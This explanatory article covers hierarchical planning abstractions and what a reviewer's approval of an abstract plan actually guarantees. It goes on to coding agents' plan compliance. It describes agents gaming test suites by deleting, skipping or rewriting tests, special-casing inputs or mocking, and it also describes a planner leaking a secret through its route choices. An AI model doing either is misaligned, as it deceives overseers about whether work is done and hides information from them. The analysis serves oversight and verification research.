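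In an example by Clement and colleagues, a factory makes part H in two stages. It first makes part G from parts A and B, on either machine M1 or machine M2. It then makes H from G, which only M2 can do. These are some of the preconditions at each level:

| Precondition | G on M1 | G on M2 | Make G | Make H from G | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is available | must | must | must | – | must |
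| M1 is available | must | – | may | – | may |
| M2 is available | – | must | may | must | may |
| G is available | – | – | – | must | – |

The last row drops out of the whole task because the first stage produces G.

The label for M2 is weaker than the correct one, "must", since every refinement needs M2 to be available, either for both stages or for the second alone. The algorithm uses only the summaries of the two stages. According to these, making G may require M2 and may leave it available afterwards, which could meet the second stage's need for it. The summaries omit that the first stage releases M2 only in the refinement that needed it to begin with.

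A reviewer can therefore trust a "must" label, but a "may" label doesn't prove that some refinement avoids the condition. Clement and colleagues accepted this imprecision because computing exact labels could require examining every legal order of all the steps, which would take as much computation as planning. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it assumes that every task has a finite expansion, so it doesn't cover recursive tasks.

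#### Using the labels

The factory also has a facilities manager, who takes the machines out of use to service them, and an inventory manager, who moves other parts around. The facilities manager can work out from the top-level summaries alone that the three plans are compatible if servicing comes first, production second and inventory last. With this order, all three managers can still choose any refinement.

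The order is slow, however, because only one manager works at a time. The summaries show that if the managers overlap their work, some refinements could conflict, but a solution might exist. To find one, the managers have to compare the summaries of their subtasks and may have to commit to particular refinements.

Summaries can also include quantities. For example, a rover can drive between two points by several paths, and its peak power use is between 4 and 6 watts depending on the path. With 3 watts available, no refinement works. With 4 watts, some refinements work, and with 6 watts, all of them do.

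Clement and colleagues found that summaries can greatly speed up planning and coordination, for example when agents can resolve their conflicts at an abstract level. Summaries can also help if they get shorter towards the top of the hierarchy, or if some decompositions cause fewer conflicts than others. If none of these conditions holds, summaries only add work.

### Exact preconditions and effects of compound tasks

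Olz, Biundo and Bercher (2021), in *Revealing Hidden Preconditions and Effects of Compound HTN Planning Tasks*, study what the executable refinements of a compound task have in common. They consider hierarchical task networks in which the subtasks have a fixed order, and they allow recursion. Their main definitions are:

- A mandatory precondition is a fact that holds in every state from which at least one refinement can be carried out.
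- A guaranteed effect is a change that results from every executable refinement, whatever the starting state.
- A possible effect is a change that results from at least one executable refinement.

In one example, a truck has to get to location C. It can drive there directly from A or from B, or it can first get to A or B and continue from there. Being at C is a guaranteed effect because the truck ends up there in every case.

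The task has no mandatory preconditions, because one refinement starts at A and another at B, but the truck must still start where some refinement can begin. Mandatory preconditions are necessary but may not be sufficient, so Olz and colleagues separately define sets of facts that are enough to make some refinement executable. Here, being at either A or B is enough.

"The truck is no longer at A" is only a possible effect, because the definitions cover every combination of facts, including the impossible state in which the truck is at both A and B. From that state, driving from B to C removes only the fact that the truck is at B, so the fact that it is at A remains. The effect becomes guaranteed if the designer excludes impossible states.

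#### The cost of an exact answer

To confirm that an effect is guaranteed, a program has to rule out every executable refinement that ends without it. Searching for such a refinement is itself a planning problem. Olz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fact is a mandatory precondition, a guaranteed effect or a possible effect is as hard as planning in the same kind of network. The problem is PSPACE-complete if recursion is absent or occurs only through the last subtask, and EXPTIME-complete if recursion is unrestricted. All known methods take exponential time in the worst case, and no method can avoid this when recursion is unrestricted.

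They therefore propose an approximation that ignores whether a refinement can be carried out. To find the effects on a fact f, the program discards every action that neither adds nor deletes f and works out which of the remaining actions could come last. The approximation counts f as guaranteed if it meets three conditions:

1. In some refinement, the last of these actions adds f.
2. In no refinement does the last of these actions delete f.
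3. Every refinement contains at least one action that adds or deletes f.

This takes polynomial time, even with recursion. The approximation includes refinements that could never run, which affects the results in different ways:

| Result of the approximation | What it implies for the executable refinements |
|---|---|
| f is a guaranteed effect | f holds after all of them |
| f is not a guaranteed effect | f may still be one |
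| f is a possible effect | Perhaps none of them has this effect |
| f is not a possible effect | None of them has this effect |

The last row can be useful for approval. If "the database is deleted" is not on the list of possible effects, no refinement ends with that change. But the list covers only the final state, so a refinement could still delete the database and then restore it.

Guaranteed effects always occur together, but possible effects may exclude one another. For the traveller with $40, GoToAirport can use up all the cash or leave the car at the airport, but not both. Olz and Bercher (2023) show in *Can They Come Together?* that, under this approximation, deciding whether a set of possible effects can occur together is NP-complete in general but takes polynomial time for any fixed number of effects.

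Some planning languages instead let the designer declare a compound task's preconditions and effects. *More than a Name?*, by Bercher, Höller and colleagues, describes "legality criteria" for such languages, which help ensure that a task's decompositions implement its intended meaning.

### Sound abstraction in the situation calculus

A high-level model can also have its own facts and actions, separate from those of the low-level model. In *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024) define when such a model is a reliable guide to the low-level one. They write both models in the situation calculus, a logical language that represents each situation as the result of a sequence of actions.

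A refinement mapping connects the two models. It assigns a low-level program to each high-level action and a low-level formula to each high-level fact. The programs can include tests and loops, and they can leave choices open. In the paper's delivery example, a shipment has to get from a warehouse to a café:

| High level | Low level |
|---|---|
| Take route A | Take an open road to L1, then an open road from there to the destination |
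| Take route B | The same, but via L3 |
| Take route C | The same, but via L4 |
| Deliver | Unload, then get a signature |
| The shipment is delivered | It is unloaded and signed for |
| The shipment has priority | The weather is bad or the shipment is express |

The high-level plan is to take route A to an intermediate location, take route C to the café, and make the delivery. In one refinement, the first step becomes taking roads a and b, the second taking roads f and g, and the third unloading and getting a signature.

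The high-level model is a sound abstraction if every state of affairs the low-level model permits has a counterpart in the high-level model. The two must agree on all the high-level facts, as translated by the mapping. A high-level action must be possible exactly when its low-level program can run to completion, and the two levels must match again after any complete run.

Banihashemi and colleagues derive three results from this definition. If a plan provably achieves a goal in the high-level model, some refinement of the plan achieves the translated goal at the low level. All executable refinements of the plan also have the same effects on the high-level facts. The planner can refine the actions one at a time, in order, without ever having to change the refinement of an earlier action.

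The last result holds because the levels match again after every completed action. Once the shipment has reached the intermediate location, route C is possible at the high level, so its program can run whichever roads the agent took before. If each of three actions has ten candidate refinements, the planner examines at most 30 candidates instead of up to 1,000 combinations. It may still have to backtrack within a single action, because a program that can run to completion may also contain dead ends.

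The guarantee is stronger than the downward refinement property, which allows the planner to fill one gap in a way that makes a later one impossible to fill. It also doesn't require separately assuming that the concrete problem is solvable. If the low-level model doesn't specify some facts, such as which roads are closed, the right refinement may depend on them. With complete information, the planner can always find a fixed sequence of low-level actions.

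#### Which differences a sound abstraction can hide

GoToAirport breaks soundness if the high-level facts include the car's location, because its two refinements leave the car in different places. For such cases, Banihashemi and colleagues suggest using more abstract facts or splitting the action into several.

The first remedy, dropping the facts about the car and the cash, would leave the high-level model unable to describe correctly when CheckBag is possible, since that depends on the cash left. The designer would instead have to keep the fact about the cash and split GoToAirport into Drive and TakeTaxi. A reviewer would then see which of the two the plan uses.

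A sound abstraction can leave out low-level differences that no high-level fact or action depends on. For example, a high-level model of the two-disk puzzle could include only the big disk and map MoveBig to a program that first moves the small disk out of the way. This abstraction can be sound even if the program permits the detour over peg 3.

#### Conditions for soundness

Banihashemi and colleagues prove that an abstraction is sound if and only if the low-level model meets three conditions:

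1. Every fact in the high-level description of the initial situation is true at the low level after translation.
2. After any sequence of completed high-level actions, the translated precondition of each high-level action holds exactly when the action's program can run to completion.
3. In the same situations, every complete run of a program changes the translated facts exactly as the high-level model specifies.

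In the delivery example, the high-level action "deliver" requires that the shipment has reached its destination. Unloading has the same precondition at the low level, and once the agent has unloaded the shipment, it can get a signature. The program can therefore run exactly when the high-level precondition holds. Afterwards the shipment is unloaded and signed for, which is how "delivered" translates to the low level.

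Route B shows why the translation of facts matters. The high-level model forbids this route for priority shipments. The mapping defines a shipment as "priority" if the weather is bad or the shipment is express, and the low-level model forbids roads to L3 in those same cases, so the two restrictions agree. But if every road from L1 to the intermediate location were closed, the high-level model would still allow route A, and the second condition would fail.

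#### Complete abstraction

A sound high-level model may contain less information than the low-level one. In the example, the high-level model doesn't specify whether the shipment has priority, so route A followed by route B is possible in that model. At the low level, the shipment is express, which makes route B impossible. The high-level model is still sound because it doesn't imply that this plan works, but someone using it to find the available options would include a plan that can't be carried out.

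In a complete abstraction, conversely, every state of affairs possible in the high-level model has a counterpart in the low-level model. If it follows from the low-level model that some refinement of a high-level plan achieves a high-level goal, it also follows from the high-level model that the plan achieves the goal. Adding the shipment's priority and a full list of the routes makes the example both sound and complete.

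An abstraction can also be complete without being sound. A planner can then use it to find every high-level plan that works, but has to check each plan it finds at the low level. Banihashemi and colleagues compare complete abstractions to theorem-increasing ones, which include the relaxed models of ABSTRIPS, and sound abstractions to theorem-decreasing ones.

#### Describing low-level actions in high-level terms

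A monitor can also use the mapping in reverse to report what an agent is doing in the terms of the approved plan. If the shipment has travelled along roads a and b, the monitor can report that the agent has taken route A. It can also report that route B or C might come next, but that delivery can't, because the shipment hasn't reached the café.

Such a report is ambiguous if the same low-level sequence could implement two different high-level plans. Banihashemi and colleagues rule this out with three requirements. Every refinement must contain at least one low-level action, no complete refinement may be extended into a longer refinement of the same high-level action, and no refinement of one high-level action may be a complete or partial refinement of another.

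### What automatic verification can check

The second and third conditions for soundness apply to every situation the agent could reach through high-level actions, and there may be infinitely many. Banihashemi and colleagues describe a system by Luo for models with finitely many states. Given a low-level model and a mapping, it checks whether any sound and complete high-level model exists. In tests on several planning domains, it did this in reasonable time for medium-sized problems.

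In *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning*, Cui, Kuang and Liu (2022) check abstractions that each cover a whole family of problems. One such family contains every problem where the goal is to clear block A, however many blocks are stacked on it. The general solution is to keep moving the top block to the table until A is clear. An abstract model could represent the stack by the number of blocks above A, with one action that lowers this number by one. The verifier would then have to prove that the low-level program for this action has that effect for a stack of any height.

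Their system translates the question into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a program that checks whether formulas can be true. The system verified the abstractions for all seven domains they tried, each within seconds. Five domains came from earlier research and two were their own.

Cui and colleagues' method checks a condition that is sufficient for soundness but not necessary, so an abstraction that fails the check may still be sound. According to Banihashemi and colleagues, the method also requires each high-level action to have a deterministic program without loops, and numbers to change by only one at a time.

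Later work by Banihashemi and colleagues covers actions with uncertain outcomes. In this setting, a high-level strategy that always reaches its goal has a low-level counterpart if the agent can always complete the high-level actions.

### Errors in abstract models

These verification methods compare one model with another, so they can't detect an error in the low-level model. In *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, Srivastava, Russell and Pinto argue that the usual ways of simplifying a real system often produce a wrong model even if the detailed model is accurate.

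One example is a PR2 robot that has to empty a dishwasher. A typical model represents the position of each dish on a grid and allows for errors in the robot's sensors and movements. It leaves out the exact shapes of the dishes and of the robot's arm. The best policy in this model may have the robot try to pick up a plate when a spatula blocks every path to it. Better sensors wouldn't help, because the model cannot represent the obstruction.

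To add a probability that picking up a plate fails, the designer would have to work out everything that could happen, which requires reasoning about the detailed system that the abstraction was supposed to replace. Since the model omits how the arm moves, it would also have to allow for the possibility that any movement breaks dishes anywhere in the kitchen.

Other abstract models fail because an action's effect depends on what happened before, as with CheckBag when the model omits the cash. Such a model can make a solvable problem look unsolvable. For example, if it omits whether a block is in the robot's gripper, no abstract plan is certain to move the block, although picking it up and then placing it always works in reality.

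Srivastava and colleagues prove that this problem can't occur if the abstraction keeps every fact that appears in a precondition or in the condition of an individual effect. Relaxed and reduced models usually drop some of these facts deliberately, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

They propose several remedies for models that can't keep all these facts. If the agent controls the missing detail, the model can treat the result as an angelic choice. If the exact effect takes too much computation to determine, the model can mark it as undetermined. For example, placing a block certainly puts it in the new location and empties the gripper, but whether it obstructs other blocks depends on detailed geometry. The model can include the certain effects and list obstructions as possible effects. A reviewer can then see which consequences the abstract plan leaves open.

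The planner also checks each abstract plan against the accurate model. If the plan can't be carried out, the check returns a reason, such as an obstruction, which the planner adds to the abstract model before looking for another plan. For robots, this check can be inconclusive. Some motion planners eventually find a path if one exists but can't prove that none does, so a program that stops them after a time limit may reject an abstract plan that would have worked.

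## What approving an abstract plan rules out

A reviewer who approves an abstract plan permits every concrete plan that counts as a refinement of it and forbids all others. If every refinement meets one of the reviewer's requirements, approval guarantees that the requirement will be met. If only some do, it depends on which refinement the planner chooses. If none do, the planner can't carry out the plan without violating the requirement.

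The planning papers define refinement and prove theorems about how planners search, but they don't analyse a reviewer's approval. The argument below, the counts of plans in the puzzle and the reading of each guarantee are therefore inferences from the papers' definitions, not published results.

### How many plans one approval permits

The two-disk puzzle has 12 solutions of up to five moves. The number permitted by approving MoveBig 1 to 3 depends on what counts as a refinement:

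| What a refinement has to do | Solutions permitted |
|---|---|
| Move the big disk once, from peg 1 to peg 3, and not otherwise | 10 |
| Include the operator MoveBig 1 to 3 | 11 |
| Start with the big disk on peg 1 and end with it on peg 3 | 12 |

The strictest definition is ordered refinement, in which inserted operators may not change any fact about the big disk. It excludes a solution in which the big disk moves via peg 2. It also excludes one in which the big disk moves to peg 3, back to peg 1 and to peg 3 again while the small disk stays on peg 2. The looser definition in the second row permits the solution with the return trip because that solution includes the approved operator.

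If only the start and end positions matter, approving the abstract plan rules out no solutions, because every solution takes the big disk from peg 1 to peg 3. The other puzzle examples use ordered refinement.

### The argument for relying on approval

A reviewer who expects approval to constrain execution needs four premises:

1. Each step has a fixed meaning.
2. The executor may only refine the approved plan.
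3. Refinement preserves what the plan established.
4. The reviewer can state their concern at the abstract level.

If these premises hold and the abstract plan meets the concern, the execution should meet it too. Each premise can fail, even in a formal planning system.

### Steps with more than one meaning

Suppose the puzzle again includes MovePair, which moves both disks together. With the facts about the small disk removed, MovePair 1 to 3 is identical to MoveBig 1 to 3. Both require the big disk to be on peg 1 and put it on peg 3.

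Knoblock defines an operator by its preconditions, deletes and adds, with no separate name. His definition of refinement requires each abstract operator to correspond to a concrete one that has the same preconditions, deletes and adds once the detail is removed. The planner can therefore carry out the approved step with either operator. If it uses MovePair, it solves the puzzle in one move, with the small disk still on top of the big one.

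A reviewer who assumed that the big disk would move alone has approved a different plan from the one they had in mind. Even ordered refinement permits this, because the only operator that changes the big disk's position corresponds to the approved step. The designer can remove the ambiguity by keeping the operators' names at the abstract level, so the reviewer can see which of the two the plan uses.

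### Executors that do more than refine

Many planners abandon an abstract plan that they can't refine, and some also change plans when nothing has failed.

The angelic A\* algorithm of Vega-Brown and Roy, for example, keeps a tree of abstract plans and always continues with the one that looks best so far. Its optimality guarantee concerns the refinements of Act, the high-level action the search starts from. If a reviewer approved one plan in the tree, the algorithm could still return a refinement of a different one.

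For the approval to be binding, the search would have to restart from the approved plan instead of Act. Even if the executor may only refine the approved plan, approving a very broad step rules out little, and approving Act itself would permit everything the agent can do.

### Facts that change during a step

In hierarchies without ordered monotonicity, refinement may change what the plan established, as MovePair could. Even a sound abstraction allows facts to change temporarily.

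In the delivery example of Banihashemi and colleagues, suppose a reviewer approves a high-level plan to take route A to location L2, take route C to the café and deliver the shipment. The reviewer doesn't want the shipment to pass through location L1. Both models use the same names for places, so "the shipment is at L1" can be stated in the high-level model, and it is false in every state of the plan.

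The low-level program for route A takes a road to L1 and then another to L2. Every refinement therefore violates the reviewer's wish, even though the abstraction is sound and the reviewer could state the wish in high-level terms. Soundness requires the two levels to agree before and after each high-level action, but not during it.

### The reviewer who wants peg 2 left empty

Return to the original puzzle, without MovePair. The abstract level includes only the big disk, and a reviewer approves MoveBig 1 to 3.

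Approving the abstract plan keeps the big disk off peg 2, but every refinement puts the small disk there before the big one moves. A reviewer who wants peg 2 to stay empty gets no warning, because no step in the plan uses the peg and the abstract model never shows a disk on it.

These are the results for the ten refinements of up to five moves:

| Concern | Refinements that meet it | Effect of approval |
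|---|---|---|
| The big disk never rests on peg 2 | 10 of 10 | Guaranteed |
| The small disk stays off peg 3 until the big disk arrives | 6 of 10 | Left to the planner |
| Peg 2 stays empty | 0 of 10 | Certain to be violated |

The first and last results also hold for longer refinements. The hierarchy has both the downward refinement property (DRP) and ordered monotonicity, but neither protects this reviewer. The DRP ensures that the planner can carry out the approved plan, but doing so puts the small disk on peg 2.

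Rejecting the plan wouldn't help either, because every solution uses peg 2. The big disk has to leave peg 1. It can go to peg 3 only if the small disk is on peg 2, and otherwise it has to go to peg 2 itself. The reviewer can't discover this from the abstract model.

Under a slightly different requirement, the abstract plan is misleading. Suppose the big disk may use peg 2 but the small disk may not. The five-move solution meets this requirement because its small disk moves only between pegs 1 and 3. Its abstract plan is MoveBig 1 to 2 followed by MoveBig 2 to 3. A reviewer who wants to protect peg 2 would probably reject this plan because it moves the big disk there, and approve MoveBig 1 to 3 instead, which has no acceptable refinement.

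The designer could add the small disk's position to the abstract level, but in a puzzle this small, that would leave no detail to abstract away. A less drastic remedy is to attach a summary of what happens inside each step. Clement and colleagues' summary information would list "the small disk is on peg 2" as a condition that holds at some point during the task, even if the task's name mentions only the big disk.

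### Properties that refinement does not preserve

A reviewer can check the concerns about pegs by reading a single concrete plan. Other concerns depend on the whole set of permitted plans, so a planner can violate them even when every plan it chooses from is acceptable on its own.

Computer security researchers have studied this problem for decades. They define a trace as the record of one execution, and a system as the set of traces it can produce. Refinement in the basic sense removes traces, for instance by settling a choice that the specification left open. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, points out that removing traces can't introduce new behaviour. If every trace has a property on its own, every remaining trace still has it.

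Confidentiality doesn't work this way. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs doesn't depend on it. One refinement always outputs h:

| Secret bit | Possible outputs before refinement | Possible outputs after refinement |
|---|---|---|
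| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The refined system does only what the original could do, but anyone who knows how it works can now read the secret from its output.

An approved plan can leak information in the same way. Suppose the planner has access to a secret bit and an observer can see peg 3. Approving MoveBig 1 to 3 permits both the three-move solution and the four-move one, in which the small disk visits peg 3 early. If the planner uses the three-move solution when the bit is 0 and the four-move one when it is 1, an observer who knows this rule learns the bit. Both plans refine the approved one and end in the same state, so a reviewer who read either plan alone would find no leak.

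#### Which properties survive

Clarkson and Schneider describe the difference with sets. An ordinary trace property P is a set of traces, and a system S satisfies it if

S ⊆ P.

Any smaller system S′ ⊆ S is then also contained in P. A hyperproperty H is a set of systems, and S satisfies it if

S ∈ H.

This definition does not require S′ to also belong to H. Refinement preserves a hyperproperty H exactly when H is subset-closed, meaning that if H contains a system, it also contains every system whose traces are a subset of that system's traces.

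Applied to some of their examples, this gives the following results:

| Requirement | Does it survive the removal of traces? |
|---|---|
| No execution writes to the network after reading a file | Yes, because each execution meets it separately |
| The executions together never output all the shares of a split secret | Yes, because fewer executions can't output more shares |
| Executions that look the same to an ordinary user at the start go on looking the same | Yes, because removing executions can't create a difference |
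| The mean response time over all executions is at most one second | No, because the refinement may remove the fast ones |
| The possible outputs don't depend on a secret | No, because the refinement may keep different outputs for different secrets |

The problem also affects the requirement about response time, not just secrets. If an abstract plan allows one execution that responds in 0.2 seconds and another that responds in 1.4, the mean is 0.8 seconds. A refinement that keeps only the slow execution raises the mean to 1.4 seconds.

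Requiring executions to keep looking the same can prevent the planner from signaling the secret in the puzzle. If the approved plan fixes when the small disk may visit peg 3, the planner can't use those visits for this. But the plan must then include everything the observer can see.

Many confidentiality definitions depend only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. Suppose the planner takes the four-move route 99 percent of the time when the secret is 1 and 1 percent of the time when it is 0. Both routes are possible in both cases, so the planner meets such a definition, but the observer can usually guess the secret.

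#### Refinement that protects secrets

Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* (2007) calls refinement's failure to preserve secrecy the "Refinement Paradox", citing earlier work by Jacob. McIver and Morgan add that it isn't really a paradox, because ordinary refinement doesn't preserve speed either. Hierarchical planning has the same limitation, because a short outline can lead to an exponentially long plan, as in the family of problems with doubling plans.

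Morgan's solution is to track every value that a secret h could still have as far as an observer can tell. He calls the set of these values, H, the "shadow". A refinement must leave the ordinary variables with values that the original program allowed, and it may not remove any value from the shadow.

If a program chooses its output freely from 0 and 1, H remains {0, 1}. If it outputs h, H shrinks to the single value the observer has just seen. Ordinary refinement allows the second program to replace the first, but Morgan's rule doesn't.

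Morgan also concludes that we must assume the observer remembers earlier values. A program that copies the secret into a visible variable and then overwrites that variable with 0 has still revealed the secret. Similarly, checking final states can't establish that an agent kept a file confidential, since the agent could have published the file and then taken it down.

Refining a plan adds detail as well as settling choices, and the added detail can leak information too. Hutter notes in *Possibilistic Information Flow Control in MAKS and Action Refinement* that replacing abstract actions with more detailed ones doesn't in general preserve information-flow properties proved at the abstract level. For example, the abstract step "store the report" may reveal nothing, but its refinement could write the report's title to a public log that the abstract model doesn't include.

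Other researchers have designed restricted forms of refinement. Mantel (2001) proposed refinement operators and proved that they preserve information-flow and other system properties. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* developed an approach called pop-refinement. Kammüller's *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (2024) extended Morgan's solution from sequential programs to infrastructures with actors and policies. If a planner doesn't use such a method, a reviewer has no reason to assume that secrecy at the abstract level will survive refinement.

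### What each guarantee lets a reviewer conclude

Some of the guarantees are more useful for approving a plan, and others for rejecting one. Rejecting a plan here means that the planner may not use any refinement of that plan.

| Guarantee | If the reviewer approves a plan | If the reviewer rejects a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Upward solution property | The plan may still be impossible to carry out | Any remaining solution refines another abstract plan, so rejecting them all leaves no solution |
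| Downward refinement property | At least one refinement works if the problem has a solution | The planner can still refine any other abstract solution if the problem has a solution |
| Ordered monotonicity | No inserted operator changes an abstract fact, but there may be no refinement | The planner can't reintroduce the rejected abstract steps as details of another plan |
| Angelic description | Some refinement works if the pessimistic set contains a goal state | The rejection costs nothing if the optimistic set contains no goal state |
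| Shared effects | Every refinement that runs to completion has the guaranteed effects | An unacceptable guaranteed effect justifies rejection, but an effect that is only possible may be avoidable |
| Sound abstraction | If the high-level model proves that the plan works, some low-level version works, and all completed versions agree on the high-level facts | Rejecting every plan that the model proves workable may still leave low-level solutions that it can't prove |

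Several entries in the approval column guarantee only that a suitable refinement exists, and this is also true when actions have uncertain outcomes. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) gives an example where a high-level strategy is certain to bring the agent to location 13. At least one low-level strategy refines it and also succeeds, but the reviewer still depends on the agent to choose such a strategy.

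Shared effects are the most useful entry for the reviewer who wants peg 2 left empty, but only if those effects include conditions that hold during a step. Reachable sets omit these conditions.

None of the six guarantees covers the planner that signals a secret through its choice of route. They concern which refinements exist and what each one does, but the leak comes from the planner's rule for choosing among them. The reviewer could detect the leak only by comparing what the planner does for different values of the secret.

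## Natural-language steps in the plans of language-model agents

A reviewer can rely on an approved plan only if each step has a fixed meaning and the executor may only refine the plan. Language-model agents usually write their plans in ordinary English and then choose actions one at a time, which meets neither requirement. A typical step in a coding agent's plan is "make the test suite pass", where the test suite is a collection of small programs that run parts of the software and compare the results with expected values.

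### What a worded step leaves out

According to Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning*, when a language model plans on its own, the prompt describes the initial state in words and the model has to work out the later states itself. Nobody has written down what each action does, so nobody can check a step against it. (Some researchers have language models write formal descriptions instead, which the next section covers.)

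The step "make the test suite pass" has no stated preconditions. It presumably requires a suite that runs and tests that are correct, but the agent may not discover that one of these conditions fails until it reaches the step. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose plan included writing a class in a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and stopped without changing any code, although it had solved the same problem without this plan. If the step had been an operator with the precondition that the file exists, a planner would have rejected the plan before execution.

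The step specifies one effect, that the tests pass. With a STRIPS operator, anything not listed as an effect stays the same. English has no such convention, and the STRIPS convention couldn't apply here anyway, because the agent has to change something else to make the tests pass and the step doesn't specify what.

A natural-language step also has no defined set of implementations, such as the decompositions in a hierarchical task network or the programs in a refinement mapping. Any series of commands that ends with passing tests could count as an implementation.

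The agent is also free to depart from the step. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan et al., 2026) describes such plans as only advisory. The model picks each action based on its current context, where the plan takes up little space and falls further back as file contents and error messages accumulate during the run.

### Six ways to make the tests pass

Suppose a suite has 200 tests, and three of them fail because a function calculates the wrong total for orders with a discount. The agent could carry out the step in any of these ways:

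| What the agent does | Changes the tests? | Repairs the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the function | No | Yes |
| Deletes the three failing tests | Yes | No |
| Marks the three tests to be skipped | Yes | No |
| Replaces the expected totals with the wrong ones | Yes | No |
| Has the function return the expected totals for exactly the orders in the tests | No | No |
| Replaces the function, in the tests only, with a stand-in that returns the right totals | Yes | No |

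In all six cases, every test that still runs passes. In the terms used for compound tasks, this is the step's only guaranteed effect, while a repaired function and three missing tests are possible effects.

*TestJack* (2026), a paper on auditing coding benchmarks, lists other methods, including programs that catch every error and report it as the type the test expects, and programs whose only working functions are the ones the tests call. It recommends changing the test inputs slightly to find code that handles them as special cases. For example, an order with one more item would expose the fifth method in the table.

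Programmers call the stand-in in the last row a mock, and it has ordinary uses, such as avoiding real payments during a test. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that among commits (saved sets of changes) that touched tests, 36 percent of those by coding agents added mocks, compared with 26 percent of the rest. Agents also added or changed test files in 23 percent of their commits, compared with 13 percent of non-agent commits. These figures don't show that agents were hiding faults, but agents edit tests often enough that a reviewer can't assume the test suite is the same at the end of a run as it was at the start.

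The reviewer presumably cares about the tests because they indicate whether the software works. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) warns that even if code passes its unit tests, incorrect code might pass them too. It recommends deliberately breaking the code, for example by changing a "less than" sign to "greater than", and checking that at least one test then fails. If the agent had deleted the only three tests that cover discounts, breaking the discount calculation would no longer make any test fail.

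Sometimes the step has no acceptable refinement. *EPISTEME* (2026) uses tasks from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass them only by altering the tests or fitting its code to them. The agent should report the faulty test instead. A reviewer who approved "make the test suite pass" for such a task would be like the one who approved MoveBig 1 to 3 but wanted peg 2 to stay empty.

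### Leaving the plan and following its words

An agent that submits its changes without running the suite hasn't followed the plan, while one that deletes the three failing tests and then runs the suite has followed the plan's wording in a way the reviewer didn't want. These faults need different remedies. Software that forces the agent to run the suite before submitting doesn't prevent it from deleting the tests. More exact wording can exclude the deletion, but it only helps if the agent follows it.

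*OSFoundry* (2026), a system in which agents write operating systems, uses a more exact format. Its plans specify which files and modules the agent may change, what the change should and should not achieve, and which observable checks it must pass. For the discount fault, the plan could limit changes to the file that contains the function, list changes to the tests as a non-goal, and require the original 200 tests to pass. These restrictions would exclude four of the five unwanted methods in the table. The agent could still treat the test orders as special cases, unless the plan also required correct totals for orders that aren't in the tests.

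Developers can also put lasting instructions in a file that the agent loads at the start of each session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Ardic and colleagues, who found test commands in the instruction files of 249 out of 300 repositories. Guidance on how to write the tests, such as how to handle mocking, was much less common.

Voria and colleagues compared 621 versions of such files with 6,541 commits by agents in 268 repositories. They turned individual instructions into scripts that check whether a commit complies. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into some that agents followed consistently and others that they essentially never followed. An average compliance rate would therefore be a poor guide to whether agents follow any particular instruction. The scripts check only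 what the instruction prescribes, so a commit can pass and still contain something the developer would have rejected.

### How closely agents follow a standard plan

The largest of these studies of plan compliance is *From Plan to Action*. Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 trajectories, or records of single runs, from SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model inspect and edit a code repository. The main tests used 497 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults reported on GitHub. SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases:

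1. **Navigation:** find and read the relevant code.
2. **Reproduction:** write a test that fails because of the fault.
3. **Patch:** change the application code.
4. **Validation:** use new tests to check the change.

#### The three measures

Plan phase compliance is the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out at least once. Plan order compliance is the largest number of phases that first occur in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases. Plan phase fidelity falls when the agent adds other kinds of activity:

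fidelity = planned phases / (planned phases + additional kinds of phase)

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three measures, which is the cube root of their product. Some simple runs would receive these scores:

| What the agent does | Phases | Order | Fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four phases in order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reproduction before navigation, then the rest in order | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
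| All four phases in order, and also runs the existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Navigation and patch only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |

An agent that skips half the plan still scores 0.63. Running the existing tests is usually good practice, but it lowers the score because the standard plan includes only new tests.

The automatic classification of actions into phases is reliable. Two people labelled 320 actions independently, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the automatic ones. But the measures depend only on the kind of action. An agent could score 1 without repairing the fault if it read the code, wrote a failing test, added a special case for that test's input and ran the test again.

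#### Results by model

Liu and colleagues tested four models under eight plan settings: the standard plan, no plan, and six variations. Two variations left out reproduction or validation. Two others added a phase, either running the existing tests at the start and end or writing a summary of the changes. The fifth moved the patch before reproduction, and in the sixth, SWE-agent repeated the standard plan every five steps.

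The models handled the standard plan quite differently. The scores here are for the version with reminders:

| Model | Behaviour under the standard plan | Overall score with reminders, solved problems | Unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | Followed the phases in order but added others | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Added almost nothing but often skipped or reordered phases | 0.85 | 0.83 |
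| GPT-5 mini | Usually skipped reproduction | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Complied least, in both phases and order | 0.71 | 0.42 |

All four models solved fewer problems without a plan, even though they still followed parts of the standard plan that they had presumably learned in training. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and large for DeepSeek-R1.

The link between compliance and success was less consistent. Under the standard plan, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied significantly more on the problems they solved, but DeepSeek-V3 did not. GPT-5 mini complied slightly more on the problems it failed to solve, but not significantly. It tended to follow the plan more closely on harder problems and to skip reproduction on easier ones, where the report often already showed where the fault was.

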